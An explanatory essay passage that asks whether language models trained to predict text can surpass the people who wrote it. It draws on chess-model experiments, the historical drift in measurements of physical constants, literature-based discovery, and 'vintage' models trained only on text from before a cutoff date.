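At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450, and the model trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Under the standard formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

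The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose Nora, Omar and Pia face the same four positions, each with one right move.

| Position | Nora | Omar | Pia | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | wrong | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 4 (a trap) | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Each of the three players gets two of the four positions right. A model that has learned their moves perfectly and plays at a temperature of 1 in effect copies a randomly chosen player on each move, so it also averages two out of four. At a temperature near zero, it gets three right, more than any of the players.

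Zhang and colleagues prove that if every player is equally likely to be the one moving in any given position, the model's average score at a temperature of 1 is the average of the players' scores, which can't be higher than the best player's score. They also prove that the model can beat the best player at low temperatures exactly when playing the most common move in each position scores higher than that player does. This happens, for instance, when each player is reliable in a different kind of position and guesses elsewhere, because the guesses are spread over many moves and the reliable player's move is the most common.

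A majority vote cancels independent errors more reliably as the number of voters grows. If a position has two plausible moves and each player independently finds the right one 60% of the time, a majority of three players is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 players about 98% of the time.

In the experiment, the advantage came from a few positions. Zhang and colleagues had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each move that the weakest-trained model chose. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised this chance by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. One would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders that others at their level would have avoided.

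After about the fifteenth move, nearly every position in the database is new, so the model can't simply be counting which moves players made there before. To give the right move the highest probability, it must have learned from other positions what players like these tend to do, and that includes something general about which moves are good.

The result is still modest compared with what people know about chess. According to McIlroy-Young and colleagues, the average rating on Lichess was 1525 in 2020, and only 5% of players were below 1000. The model, trained on some of the site's worst players, therefore played at close to the level of the site's average player. It was better than all the players it was trained on, but hundreds of thousands of other people could have identified its mistakes.

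### Mistakes that players share

Voting fails on the trap in position 4. Suppose 80% of players take a pawn that they should leave alone. A model that gives this move a probability of 80% predicts perfectly. It takes the pawn 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 and every time at a temperature near zero. Lowering the temperature removes the errors that players make separately but increases the ones that most of them share.

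This may be why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a stronger player who makes random mistakes. Consistent with this, they found that the moves in the training games varied less as the rating limit rose. They could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, mainly in openings and endings.

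Stronger players don't always correct a shared mistake either. Anderson and colleagues found several common endgame positions in which higher-rated players blunder more often. In each of their examples, the player had a forced win and nothing to gain in the long run by giving it up. Perhaps the stronger players were following a rule that usually works. In such positions, adding stronger players to the vote would make its result worse.

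Abreu and colleagues, who simulated the experts with scattered errors described earlier, call this averaging "skill denoising". They accept that a majority vote is unreliable because people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions. They describe two other ways a model can outperform its sources.

"Skill selection" occurs when people write more about what they know. Suppose two players have each studied a different opening, each plays their own in 90% of their games, and each always goes wrong in the other's. Either player would score 50% if tested equally on both openings. But 90% of the games in each opening come from the player who understands it, so a model trained on all the games scores 90% even at a temperature of 1. The proof about averages doesn't apply, because the two players are no longer equally likely to be making the move in a given opening. Selection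 can also overcome a common misconception if the people who hold it seldom write about the subject.

The other way is "skill generalization", in which a model combines what different people know to answer a question none of them could answer alone, as with the price of the sandwich. Abreu and colleagues test this with questions that need two facts, such as where a person was born and who governs that place, when no single expert has both. This is the only one of the three ways that could produce an answer nobody in the training text would have given.

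In chess, a winning move that no player ever considers gets almost no votes at any temperature, and no specialist has studied it. A tablebase finds it by working through the rules. A model trained on human games could find it only by doing some of the same calculation, and the *Transcendence* experiments give no evidence that models do this. Zhang and colleagues say that their method removes errors, and they don't claim that it lets a model find solutions a human expert couldn't.

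## Case notes and measurements written before anyone knew the answer

A predictor with enough computing power could work out which chess moves are blunders from the rules and the position, but it couldn't work out what is in a patient's blood by calculation alone. Much text records what happened to people who could observe something but not explain it, and calculation alone won't supply the explanation they lacked.

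### A blood result that the doctor can simply read

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a medical example in *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A hospital report describes a patient who became confused and developed tremors on the third day, and the next word will give the level of ammonia in his blood. The doctor has the lab result and needs no skill to finish the sentence, but a model in training has to guess. In the example, the model assigns a probability of 70% to "elevated", 20% to "normal", and the rest to other words.

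The next word is "normal", so the model's loss is 2.32 bits. It would have been 0.51 bits if the word had been "elevated". Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers very slightly to make "normal" more likely in that context. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, after enough of these corrections, the model makes some diagnoses better than most doctors do. They don't know whether language models will get good enough to automate science, but they say that training on human text doesn't rule it out.

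The sceptic can reasonably reply that a model that gets better at guessing ammonia levels may just be learning what doctors know. Medical textbooks already explain that a failing liver stops clearing ammonia from the blood, and that the ammonia then affects the brain.

In *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Reeves adapts an example he credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. In his version, the disease is new and no doctor understands it, so no textbook explains it. A bat farmer comes in with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor writes both down. A weak model might guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". Reeves argues that to keep improving, a model eventually has to build a theory of the disease, which could also be used to predict which medicine will help.

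Suppose half of all patients with this cough develop a fever. A predictor that has learned only this loses 1 bit per patient. Suppose also that half the patients have handled bats in the past fortnight, and that 90% of these get the fever, compared with 10% of the others. The notes record who handled bats and who got the fever, but no doctor has compared the notes. A predictor that has learned this pattern loses 0.47 bits per patient. In the terms used earlier, this truth is patterned, and because nobody knows it, the sceptic's first premise is false.

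The regularity is still much less than a theory of the disease, since a predictor can use it without any information about what bats carry. It may also be a bad guide to treatment. If doctors give a drug only to the sickest patients, the notes may show more deaths among patients who took it, even if it saves lives. A model that predicts the notes well should assign a higher probability to death after a mention of the drug. To learn that the drug helps, it would need notes that record how ill patients were before treatment, or something similar.

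Some evidence suggests that medical records contain more information than experts use. Cunningham mentions research going back to the 1950s in which simple linear formulas did better than experts at clinical judgments based on a few cues. But those formulas combined a handful of numbers and were not trained on text, and he knew of no clear case of a language model beating people by finding a pattern they had missed.

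### Factors, results and engine moves

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* includes several other examples of text that is easier to write than to predict. One is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633, but a predictor sees 8,633 first and has to find 89. If the primes came first, it would only have to multiply. Yudkowsky says that GPT models obviously won't manage this for primes of any significant size.

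He makes the same point with hashes, which are strings that a computer can easily produce from a text but can't feasibly turn back into it. If a web page gives the hash before the text, a predictor would have to reverse the hash to predict the text from it.

Yudkowsky also mentions the results sections of scientific papers. A reader commenting on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* points out that if people could predict these sections, they wouldn't have needed to run the experiments. The same reader suggests share price records as another example, and the Stockfish games in the post are similar.

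Like the detective novel, these examples show that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. But they don't show that predicting a mistake takes knowledge that the person making it lacked, because nobody in them makes a mistake that we have to predict. The factors are correct, the paper reports what the instruments showed, and Stockfish plays better than the person copying out its moves.

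Suppose instead that the list of primes was written by a schoolboy who tests each number by trying every divisor up to 50. He will correctly leave out 8,621, which is 37 × 233, but will wrongly include 8,633, which is 89 × 97. Knowing the factors helps to predict which numbers he gets wrong, but as with the chess blunders, anyone with enough patience can work out the factors from the number.

### Where Venus will be and where it was seen

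Cunningham's two prompts about Venus show the difference between predicting what an astronomer believes and predicting what he will observe. The first is a question about where Venus will be on June 16th, and the second is the start of a record of where it was seen.

Suppose an astronomer's tables put a planet two degrees from its real position. On June 15th he hasn't observed the planet yet, so if we ask him where it is, he will answer from the tables. A predictor that has the tables can give his answer exactly, and knowing the real position wouldn't help. On the 16th, he looks through his telescope and writes down what he sees. To predict that entry, we need the real position, because a prediction from the tables would be two degrees off.

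Case notes contain both opinions and observations. "I suspect influenza" depends on what the doctor believes, while "temperature 39.4" depends on the patient. If a model has learned a pattern that doctors or astronomers have missed, it should use the pattern to predict the observations but mostly not the opinions. Cunningham suggests that people could find such a pattern by having a model complete many future log entries and then searching its predictions.

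A sentence can also be a mix of the two kinds. If the doctor noticed an odd rash but left it out of his notes, knowing the real disease could help predict which wrong diagnosis he will make, because the disease caused the rash. An astronomer whose telescope reading differs from his tables may suspect the telescope, adjust it and look again. His log entry then depends partly on the tables and partly on the true value, which nobody knows, and it may be a wrong number somewhere between the two.

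### The electron's charge after Millikan

The best-known example of this kind of error is about the charge of the electron. Early estimates came from clouds of water droplets and, according to APS Physics, averaged over many particles of various sizes. The physicist Robert Millikan and his students instead isolated single drops, using oil because water evaporated too quickly. They measured how fast a drop fell through the air and how fast an electric field pulled it back up. They could calculate the drop's charge from these speeds if they knew the viscosity of air.

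In 1913, Millikan published a value of 159.2 zeptocoulombs (1 zC is 10⁻²¹ coulombs) for the size of an electron's charge. His value was about 0.6% too low because he used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In 2019, an international agreement defined the charge as exactly 160.2176634 zC.

SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's story of what happened next. By his account, each new published value was a little higher than the last, starting from Millikan's, until they settled at the right level. He explained that physicists who got a number far above Millikan's looked for a reason it was wrong, but didn't look so hard when their number was close to his.

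We can turn this story into a simple model. Let T be the true charge and k the fraction of the remaining distance that each new value covers:

new value = last value + k(T − last value) + random error

If T is 160.2, k is a quarter and there is no random error, the published values are 159.2, 159.45, 159.64, 159.78 and so on. Each one is wrong, and each depends on the true value, which the physicist who published it didn't know. In his comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Kulveit divides a person's errors into random ones, which he compares to lottery numbers, and systematic ones, which are often easiest to predict by reproducing the process that caused them. The pull towards the last value in this model is systematic.

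To see what the truth is worth, suppose the random error has a standard deviation of 0.25 zC. Suppose also that a predictor without the truth considers it equally likely to be above or below the last value, with a standard deviation of 1 zC. If both follow bell curves, knowing T lowers the average loss on the next value by

½ log₂(1 + k² × 1² / 0.25²)

bits. (The average is over many quantities of this kind, since the electron has only one charge.)

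| Fraction of the distance covered by each new value | Saving from knowing the truth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits |
| 1/4 | 0.50 bits |
| 1/2 | 1.16 bits |
| 1 | 2.04 bits |

A physicist with a fraction of 0 reports Millikan's value, apart from some random error, whatever his own instruments show. He is like the mate who hasn't looked in the hold. With a fraction of 1, he reports what he measured, like an astronomer who trusts his telescope. At fractions in between, his report is biased towards Millikan's error, and knowing the true value helps to predict how wrong he will be.

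### Whether the values really crept up

The published values fit Feynman's story badly. These come from SciPython's list, with the methods added.

| Year | Published by | Method | Charge (zC) | Stated uncertainty (zC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 159.20 | 0.30 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 159.24 | 0.23 |
| 1929 | Birge | Review | 159.11 | 0.16 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 159.88 | 0.48 |
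| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 160.31 | 0.10 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 160.23 | 0.02 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 160.71 | 0.37 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 158.50 | 0.27 |
| 1939 | Dunnington | Review | 160.19 | 0.01 |

If you pick out Millikan, Wadlund, Bäcklin and Bearden's first result, you get a rising series like the one Feynman described, but no single fraction fits the steps. Wadlund covered 4% of the distance from Millikan's value to the true one, Bäcklin covered 65% of what remained, and Bearden overshot. Most of the rise came within about three years, soon after physicists began using ruled gratings to measure X-ray wavelengths directly. With a known wavelength, they could measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal without relying on Millikan's value for the electron's charge. From the spacing they could calculate the number of atoms in a given mass, and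 from that the charge of one electron, without using the viscosity of air.

SciPython finds only two experiments using other methods that seem tied to Millikan's low value, and one of those has an error bar that includes the modern value. Bäcklin and Flemberg's 1936 result is also hard to explain as reluctance to disagree, because it was even lower than Millikan's, and most physicists had by then accepted a higher value.

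Oil-drop results could also be too low without anyone copying Millikan's result. In his calculation, the charge varies with the viscosity to the power of 3/2, so a viscosity about 0.4% too low makes the charge about 0.6% too low. Anyone who repeated the experiment with the same viscosity would make the same error. The experimenter is like the pupil who follows a faulty rule, except that the predictor can't see the problem the experimenter is working on. To work out the wrong answer, the predictor would need both the faulty viscosity and the real charge. Knowing the real charge could therefore help to predict these errors even if Feynman was wrong about their cause.

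Millikan's handling of his data may have made his value look more certain than it was. According to Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Millikan wrote that his paper included every drop from sixty consecutive days of work, but his notebook shows that he left some out. He had good reasons for omitting many of them, but he discarded a few only because their charges were too far from the value he believed in. The statistics paper *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) calculates wider error bars from his published data and suggests that they might have helped later researchers reach the right value sooner.

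### Better evidence that expectations affect measurements

Jeng describes a clearer case from 1915, when Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. Their model implied a value of 1 and they measured 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. The American physicist Samuel Barnett had independently measured 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing about Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

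De Haas later measured 1.2, 1.11 and 1.55. He started from a theory instead of an earlier measurement, but his results otherwise resemble the model, covering 20%, 11% and 55% of the distance from the theory's value of 1 to the true value of 2. A predictor that had only his theory would predict results scattered on both sides of 1, while one that also had the true value would predict results between 1 and 2. The historian Peter Galison speculates that Einstein and de Haas corrected the faults in their apparatus that raised the result and left the ones that lowered it.

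Expectations can also influence the calculations that follow an experiment. Jeng recounts how William Fairbank's group searched for free quarks, particles that should carry a third of an electron's charge. The group measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and 0.328 electrons on small metal spheres, close to −1/3, 0 and 1/3. The physicists then added a random number to the data, repeated the analysis, and removed the number only after finishing the calculations. This time, they got 0.189 and 0.253. Their theory would have helped us predict the first results but not the second.

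*Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) describes experiments on the speed of light, published between 1935 and 1941, that gave 299,774, then 299,771 twice, then 299,776 kilometres per second. Raymond Birge, who compiled the best estimates of physical constants, recommended 299,776 ± 4 in 1942. The right value is about 299,792. From 1947, new methods gave 299,793, 299,796 and 299,792.4.

These values stayed nearly the same for years and then jumped. Knowing the real speed would have barely improved predictions of the results from 1937 to 1941, and giving it too much weight would have made the predictions worse. Knowing it would have helped a great deal with the postwar results. How much the truth helps a predictor can therefore change within a single series, depending on whether experimenters are guided by each other's results or by their own instruments.

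In 1957, Birge noted that eight of the earlier results, from six investigators using four methods, agreed with one another about twice as well as their error bars implied. He concluded that an experimenter keeps looking for faults until his result is near the accepted value, and "Then he stops!" Isaac points out that Birge had contributed to the problem himself. Birge had proposed 299,776 as early as 1934, and he got the 1935 result's uncertainty of ± 6 by separating "good" observations from "bad" ones. With all the observations included, it would have been ± 13.3.

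A predictor could have noticed that these results agreed too well and trusted the error bars less, though it couldn't have told from this whether the true speed was higher or lower. The same caution applies widely. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined the history of measurements and recommended values for the fundamental constants, and found that physicists consistently reported uncertainties smaller than their actual errors. They compare this to the overconfidence psychologists find when people judge how uncertain they are.

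Learning that physicists tend to understate their errors can improve predictions a lot, and it requires no information about the real speed of light. Suppose a predictor in 1942 treats Birge's ± 4 as the standard deviation of a bell curve. Its loss on the measurement of 299,792.7 ± 0.25 that Erik Bergstrand published in 1950 is about 12.5 bits higher than it would have been on a result equal to Birge's value. If it had tripled the ± 4 to allow for overconfidence, its loss on Bergstrand's result would have been about 9.5 bits lower. If physicists had estimated their error bars correctly, tripling them would have raised its loss by only about 0.9 bits per result on average.

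Results usually scatter more widely than their error bars allow, but Jeng mentions one exception that Henrion and Fischhoff found. When physicists compared the official American standard for electrical resistance with the definition of the ohm, they expected a ratio of 1. Given their error bars, the chance of getting results as close to 1 as theirs was only 1 in 200.

### The speed of light in the survey records

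Some records implied the correct speed of light before anyone worked it out from them. During the Second World War, the British guided bombers with a radar system called Oboe, which calculated distances from signal travel times and the speed of light. Isaac recounts that engineers found systematic discrepancies when they used the official value, and that most of these disappeared when they used 299,787.6 km/s.

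Carl Aslakson later had the same problem with Shoran, an American radar system that he was adapting for surveying. Its distances disagreed with those from ground surveys, so he looked for faults in his devices and calculations. As a last resort, he worked backwards from the surveyed distances and got 299,792.4 kilometers per second for the speed of light. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair had already compared radar and map distances for the Army Map Service and found the single multiplier that best reconciled them. Her multiplier implied a speed of 299,792.3.

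With Birge's value, a radar distance of 300 kilometres would be about 16 metres too short. A predictor trained on these records could learn such differences and so give more accurate probabilities for the next distance in a surveyor's log. If asked for the speed of light, it should still answer 299,776 kilometres per second, as a physicist of the time would have. This is a real counterpart to Cunningham's Venus example, because records that people had made for another purpose contained a pattern that reflected the true speed.

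### Whether the drift gives the truth away

The sceptic's best answer is that if published values drift towards the truth, a predictor can learn the drift from the corpus and extrapolate without knowing the truth.

In the simple model without random error, three wrong values are enough to work out the right one exactly. The values 159.2, 159.45 and 159.6375 rise by 0.25 and then by 0.1875, so the second step is three quarters of the first. If the steps keep shrinking at this rate, the remaining ones will add up to 0.5625, which takes the series to the right value, 160.2.

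When measurements contain random error, the drift reveals less about the true value. In the example where k is a quarter, knowing the truth saves 0.5 bits on the first value after Millikan's. The predictor then learns a little from each published value about where the series is heading, so the saving falls to 0.29 bits on the second value, 0.21 on the third and 0.16 on the fourth, about a third of what it was on the first. This also assumes that the predictor has already learned how strongly earlier values influence physicists, perhaps from the histories of other constants.

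The real series would have been less helpful. Between 1913 and 1928, SciPython's list contains only one other value, Millikan's 1917 result, which repeated 159.20. Wadlund's value was 0.04 higher, well within his stated uncertainty of 0.23, so at the end of 1928 there was hardly any drift to extrapolate. The speed-of-light results before the war didn't move steadily in either direction. In both cases, the published values probably didn't contain the truth until new methods changed them.

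Where a drift does exist, the sceptic who gives this answer gives up the first two premises of the original reply, because no physicist in the simple model knows that the charge is 160.2 and nobody has written it down. The sceptic can still say that people's writings together imply this value, as with the price of the sandwich, but a predictor that worked it out would have a more accurate value than the best physicist alive.

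People eventually noticed these patterns. In 1980, the Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements of subatomic particles, published graphs of how accepted values had changed and warned about experimenters who keep correcting a result until it agrees with earlier ones. The corpus now contains such warnings, along with the exact charge of the electron and the speed of light. A present-day model that predicts Wadlund's 1928 result well could therefore be relying on facts that people worked out later, and only a corpus that ends before those facts were known would rule this out.

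## Models trained only on text from before a discovery

Researchers can end the training text before a discovery, which removes the later corrections that the sceptic's reply depends on. But the older text may still imply the discovery, even if nobody had yet drawn that conclusion.

### Fish oil and cold fingers

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, wrote in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986) that a conclusion can follow from two published findings but stay undiscovered because nobody has read them together. He added that no library search can guarantee finding everything relevant to a problem, so we can't rule out that the published literature implies more undiscovered conclusions.

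Swanson's best-known example, from a second paper the same year, is about Raynaud's disease, which causes attacks, usually in the cold, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up. Doctors had reported that many patients have unusually thick blood and platelets that clump too easily. In a separate group of articles, other researchers had reported that eating fish oil makes blood thinner, platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to constrict. Swanson read both groups and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. He had found no earlier article that made the connection.

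In 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a controlled trial with 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. So the older articles had implied a hypothesis that was right for some patients. This inference was weaker than the one about the sandwich, because the sandwich's price followed with certainty from the two posts about lunch.

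In 1985, nobody knew that fish oil might help, so the sceptic's first premise was false in this case. The second was half true, because people had written down the supporting findings but not the conclusion.

Inferring that fish oil helps Raynaud's patients would have lowered the loss of a model trained on the articles of 1985 only if it helped the model predict some of that text. For example, notes on patients who happened to eat a lot of mackerel might have recorded fewer attacks, which the inference would have helped to predict. If the corpus contained no such notes, the conclusion was implicit in the text, but training would not have rewarded a model for drawing it.

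### Materials ranked from old abstracts

Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues tried to find such connections by computer in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019). They trained a simple program on about 3.3 million abstracts of scientific papers to predict which words appear near each other. The program learns a list of 200 numbers for every word, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists.

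The researchers then looked for thermoelectric materials, which turn temperature differences into electricity. They ranked materials by how closely each one's list of numbers matched the list for the word "thermoelectric". Some ranked high even though no abstract had mentioned them together with thermoelectricity. This can happen because the abstracts describe them in the same terms as known thermoelectrics, for example as semiconductors with a certain kind of chemical structure.

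Tshitoyan and colleagues tested the rankings by repeating the procedure using only abstracts from before a given year and checking the results against papers published afterwards. On average, a material in the top 50 was about eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be studied as a thermoelectric within five years. Researchers later reported three of the top five candidates from abstracts published before 2009 as promising. One of them, a compound of copper, gallium and tellurium, turned out to be among the best thermoelectrics known. The first paper on its performance came out in 2012.

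The comparison with random materials is an easy test, because many of them have no useful electrical properties. When the researchers restricted the comparison to materials calculated to have a band gap, as semiconductors do, the advantage fell to a factor of about three. A material could also be studied without working well. The people who chose what to study next had read many of the same abstracts, so the program may partly have predicted their choices rather than the materials' behaviour.

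Even so, this program was trained only to predict words and was tiny compared with a language model. It picked out materials that nobody had yet described as thermoelectric, using only what people had written about them for other reasons. This is reason to doubt that a model can learn only what the writers of its training text knew.

### Language models with a cutoff

A vintage model is a language model trained from scratch using only text from before a chosen date. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford announced Talkie-1930 in *Introducing talkie* (2026), and in April 2026 it was the largest vintage model its makers knew of. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller one, TypewriterLM. Michael Hla, who publishes his models as mhla, made GPT-1900, and a team of economic historians led by Daniel Göttlich made the Ranke-4B family. *Lüshi-1840*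 (Liu, 2026) describes a model of classical Chinese.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens of English | end of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens of English, 98% from Harvard Library's books | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several, from 1913 to 1946 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens of English books and newspapers | 1900 |
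| Lüshi-1840 | 0.98 billion | 12,262 Chinese books, 1.28 billion characters | 1840 |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. All of these models are small by current standards, largely because not much old text survives in a form computers can read. Even Talkie's training text is less than a fiftieth the size of Llama 3's.

### How later text gets past the cutoff

A cutoff can fail badly, as it did in Liu's first attempt at a Chinese model. Open collections of old Chinese books don't give publication dates, so Liu used a program that dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. One of the books was the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929. The program matched his surname to the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. Most of the books in the corpus came from before 1644, but it also had thousands of mentions of emperors who reigned after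 1850. When Liu gave the model a list of reign names ending with the one current in 1840, the model's top prediction was the first character of the following reign name, which came into use in 1851.

For the second attempt, a modern language model sorted the books by title, category and opening lines, and rules deleted paragraphs that mentioned later emperors, modern scholars or publishing houses. Liu then searched the new corpus for signs of later text that the rules had not used, and found at least four books probably written after 1840, a note from 1921, and 2,741 comments by a twentieth-century editor in one medical classic. Liu's tests of the finished model showed no sign of this material.

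English books usually have a printed date, but the date can mislead too. A library catalogue may list a journal under the year it began, so volumes from decades later pass the filter. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to volumes like these. The model had information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, despite a cutoff of 1913. They also report that Talkie correctly names the American president of 1936.

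Converting page images into text can also introduce modern knowledge. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) reports that Talkie's makers used older character-recognition software because modern AI systems can insert present-day facts when they misread an old page.

A filter that rejects every text with a date after the cutoff or a suspicious name would also remove genuine old documents. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes Polish models trained on text up to 1918. A Polish document from 1908 mentions 1968 because a loan was due to be paid off that year, and "Stalin" appears as an ordinary surname in a 1914 newspaper.

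Even a model trained on a clean corpus can pick up modern knowledge when its developers go on to train it to answer questions. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900 learned to do this from answers that modern language models had written freely. For this step, they trained TypewriterLM only on answers whose words came from a passage published before 1913, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, notes that Talkie learned from questions and answers taken from reference works published before 1931. But Luo and colleagues report that it was then trained by reinforcement learning on feedback from a modern AI, which could pass on modern habits of thought.

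### Checking a cutoff by measuring loss

A description of an event should be harder for a model to predict if the model has never read about the event. Luo and colleagues measured this with short descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The loss of the vintage models began to rise shortly before their cutoffs and stayed higher afterwards. The loss of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed flat and fell slightly for recent events.

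Liu used two year-by-year Chinese histories, the main one compiled between 1914 and 1927. Relative to a modern model's loss, Lüshi-1840's loss was 38% higher on events after 1840 than on earlier events. For modern general-purpose models, the difference was 1% or less.

To find out what this test measures, Liu trained two smaller models, one on the Lüshi-1840 corpus and the other on that corpus plus later court records and some other books, which made it 2.7% larger. The extra text cut the rise from 33% to 16%. The two models' losses were almost equal in every decade up to the 1810s and diverged in the 1820s, where the added court records begin. So the test mostly measures whether a model's training text includes the sources for a given decade. Lüshi-1840's corpus has few court records from after 1820, so on this measure its real cutoff is nearer 1820 than 1840.

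These averages are a poor way to detect a single leaked page. One paragraph from a later textbook could spoil a test of whether a model can work out quantum theory without having read about it, and still not noticeably change the model's loss on a history of the period. We would have to search the corpus specifically for text about quantum theory.

### How much the models have learned about their own past

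A low rate of leaks is impressive only if the model can answer questions about earlier events. Luo and colleagues asked the models 1,744 questions about historical events and used a modern model to grade the answers. To meet the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and some correct information that wasn't already in the question. The looser standard didn't require the year.

| Version trained to answer questions | Before the cutoff, strict | Before the cutoff, looser | After the cutoff, looser |
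|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |

GPT-1900 leaks the least information from after its cutoff in this comparison, but it also recalls the least from before it. The questions are also skewed towards famous events, because Luo and colleagues kept only questions that a modern model could answer.

Without the question-answering training, Talkie met the strict standard on 2.9% of earlier events. The training may have taught it some new facts, but the large improvement suggests that the base model already contained many facts that it did not state when asked. A wrong answer from a base model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the fact.

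The wording of a test also affects scores. In one common benchmark, a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene from four options. Luo and colleagues rewrote 2,048 of these scenes in early nineteenth-century prose, so that someone baking cookies might bake biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, and GPT-1900's from 32% to 36%. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%.

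A vintage model can beat a larger modern one on questions about the period its training text covers. Educated men in old China had a courtesy name as well as a given name, and Liu had models match people to their courtesy names from four options. For people who died before 1800, Lüshi-1840 was right 82% of the time, compared with 73% for a modern model with seven times as many parameters. For people born in 1840 or later, Lüshi-1840 was right 35% of the time, compared with 66% for the modern model.

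### GPT-1900 and the physics it had not read

Hla gave GPT-1900 observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain and tested whether it could reason about why the old theory failed. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Light below a certain frequency releases no electrons, however bright it is, though a wave theory of light suggests that bright enough light should. In 1905, Albert Einstein explained the effect by supposing that light delivers its energy in packets.

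The prompt supplies the observation, so the model only has to explain the experimental result, not predict it. People had enough evidence to look for an explanation once they had made that observation. The explanation may be derivable from old physics together with the result.

Before the test, Hla trained the model further on physics texts, then on answering questions, and finally with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers, and a program scores them and adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, a description of one resulting version, Hla reports a physics score of 0.58 for that version and names a later one, v11, as the best. Hla also warns that the model should be expected to do well only on physics prompts.

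The figure of 0.58 is hard to interpret because the description doesn't give the highest possible score or the score before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much each stage contributed. Hla also selected this version because its test score had peaked at that point in training, and selecting the best of many scores tends to overstate performance slightly.

Reinforcement learning may also have supplied some of the answer. Somebody has to decide what counts as a good explanation in order to score one, presumably with modern physics in mind. A grade of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, but ten such grades could in principle single out one explanation from about a thousand. After thousands of graded attempts, a model could answer "light comes in packets" because that answer earned rewards, without having inferred it from the observation. We could check this by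 telling the model that bright red light does release electrons, as the wave theory suggests. If the model reasons from the observation, it should no longer answer that light comes in packets.

The dates pose a more basic problem. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the physics texts used in the training that led to v6 and v11 ran up to 1905. By then Max Planck had explained the colours of glowing objects by assuming that they exchange energy in fixed amounts, and Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had explained radioactivity as atoms of one element turning into another. *GPT-1905*, Hla's description of a sister model with a 1905 cutoff, confirms that text of this date covers Planck's early work, though not Einstein's packets of light. So the training text may have contained the beginnings of the modern answer on glowing objects and radioactivity, two of the three subjects in the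 test.

The standard base model was also trained on some later data, as mhla acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, although *Pre-1900 Corpus* describes every document in the training corpus as published before 1900. mhla therefore trained a second base model on pre-1900 text alone, then trained it further on only pre-1900 physics texts, filtered for anachronisms. mhla planned to give this version question-answering training and reinforcement learning, like the standard one. Its description gives no physics score, and the 0.58 is the standard version's score. *GPT-1900 Drafts* lists checkpoints from the second version among experimental ones "not for general use".

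The clean version's performance before any reinforcement learning would be the most useful result for the argument about prediction. If it explained the photoelectric effect correctly at that stage, only the prompt and the old texts could have contributed to the explanation.

### Ignorance that needs no suppression

Vintage models avoid a problem described in the earlier section on misconceptions, where modern models told to forget later events kept using them. Kocur writes that a model trained on old text "has no posterior knowledge to suppress". If TypewriterLM continues a London solicitor's diary from July 1914, it doesn't have to leave out the outbreak of war in August, unless later text leaked into its training data. It can predict his holiday plans from the diaries and letters of people who also didn't know war was coming.

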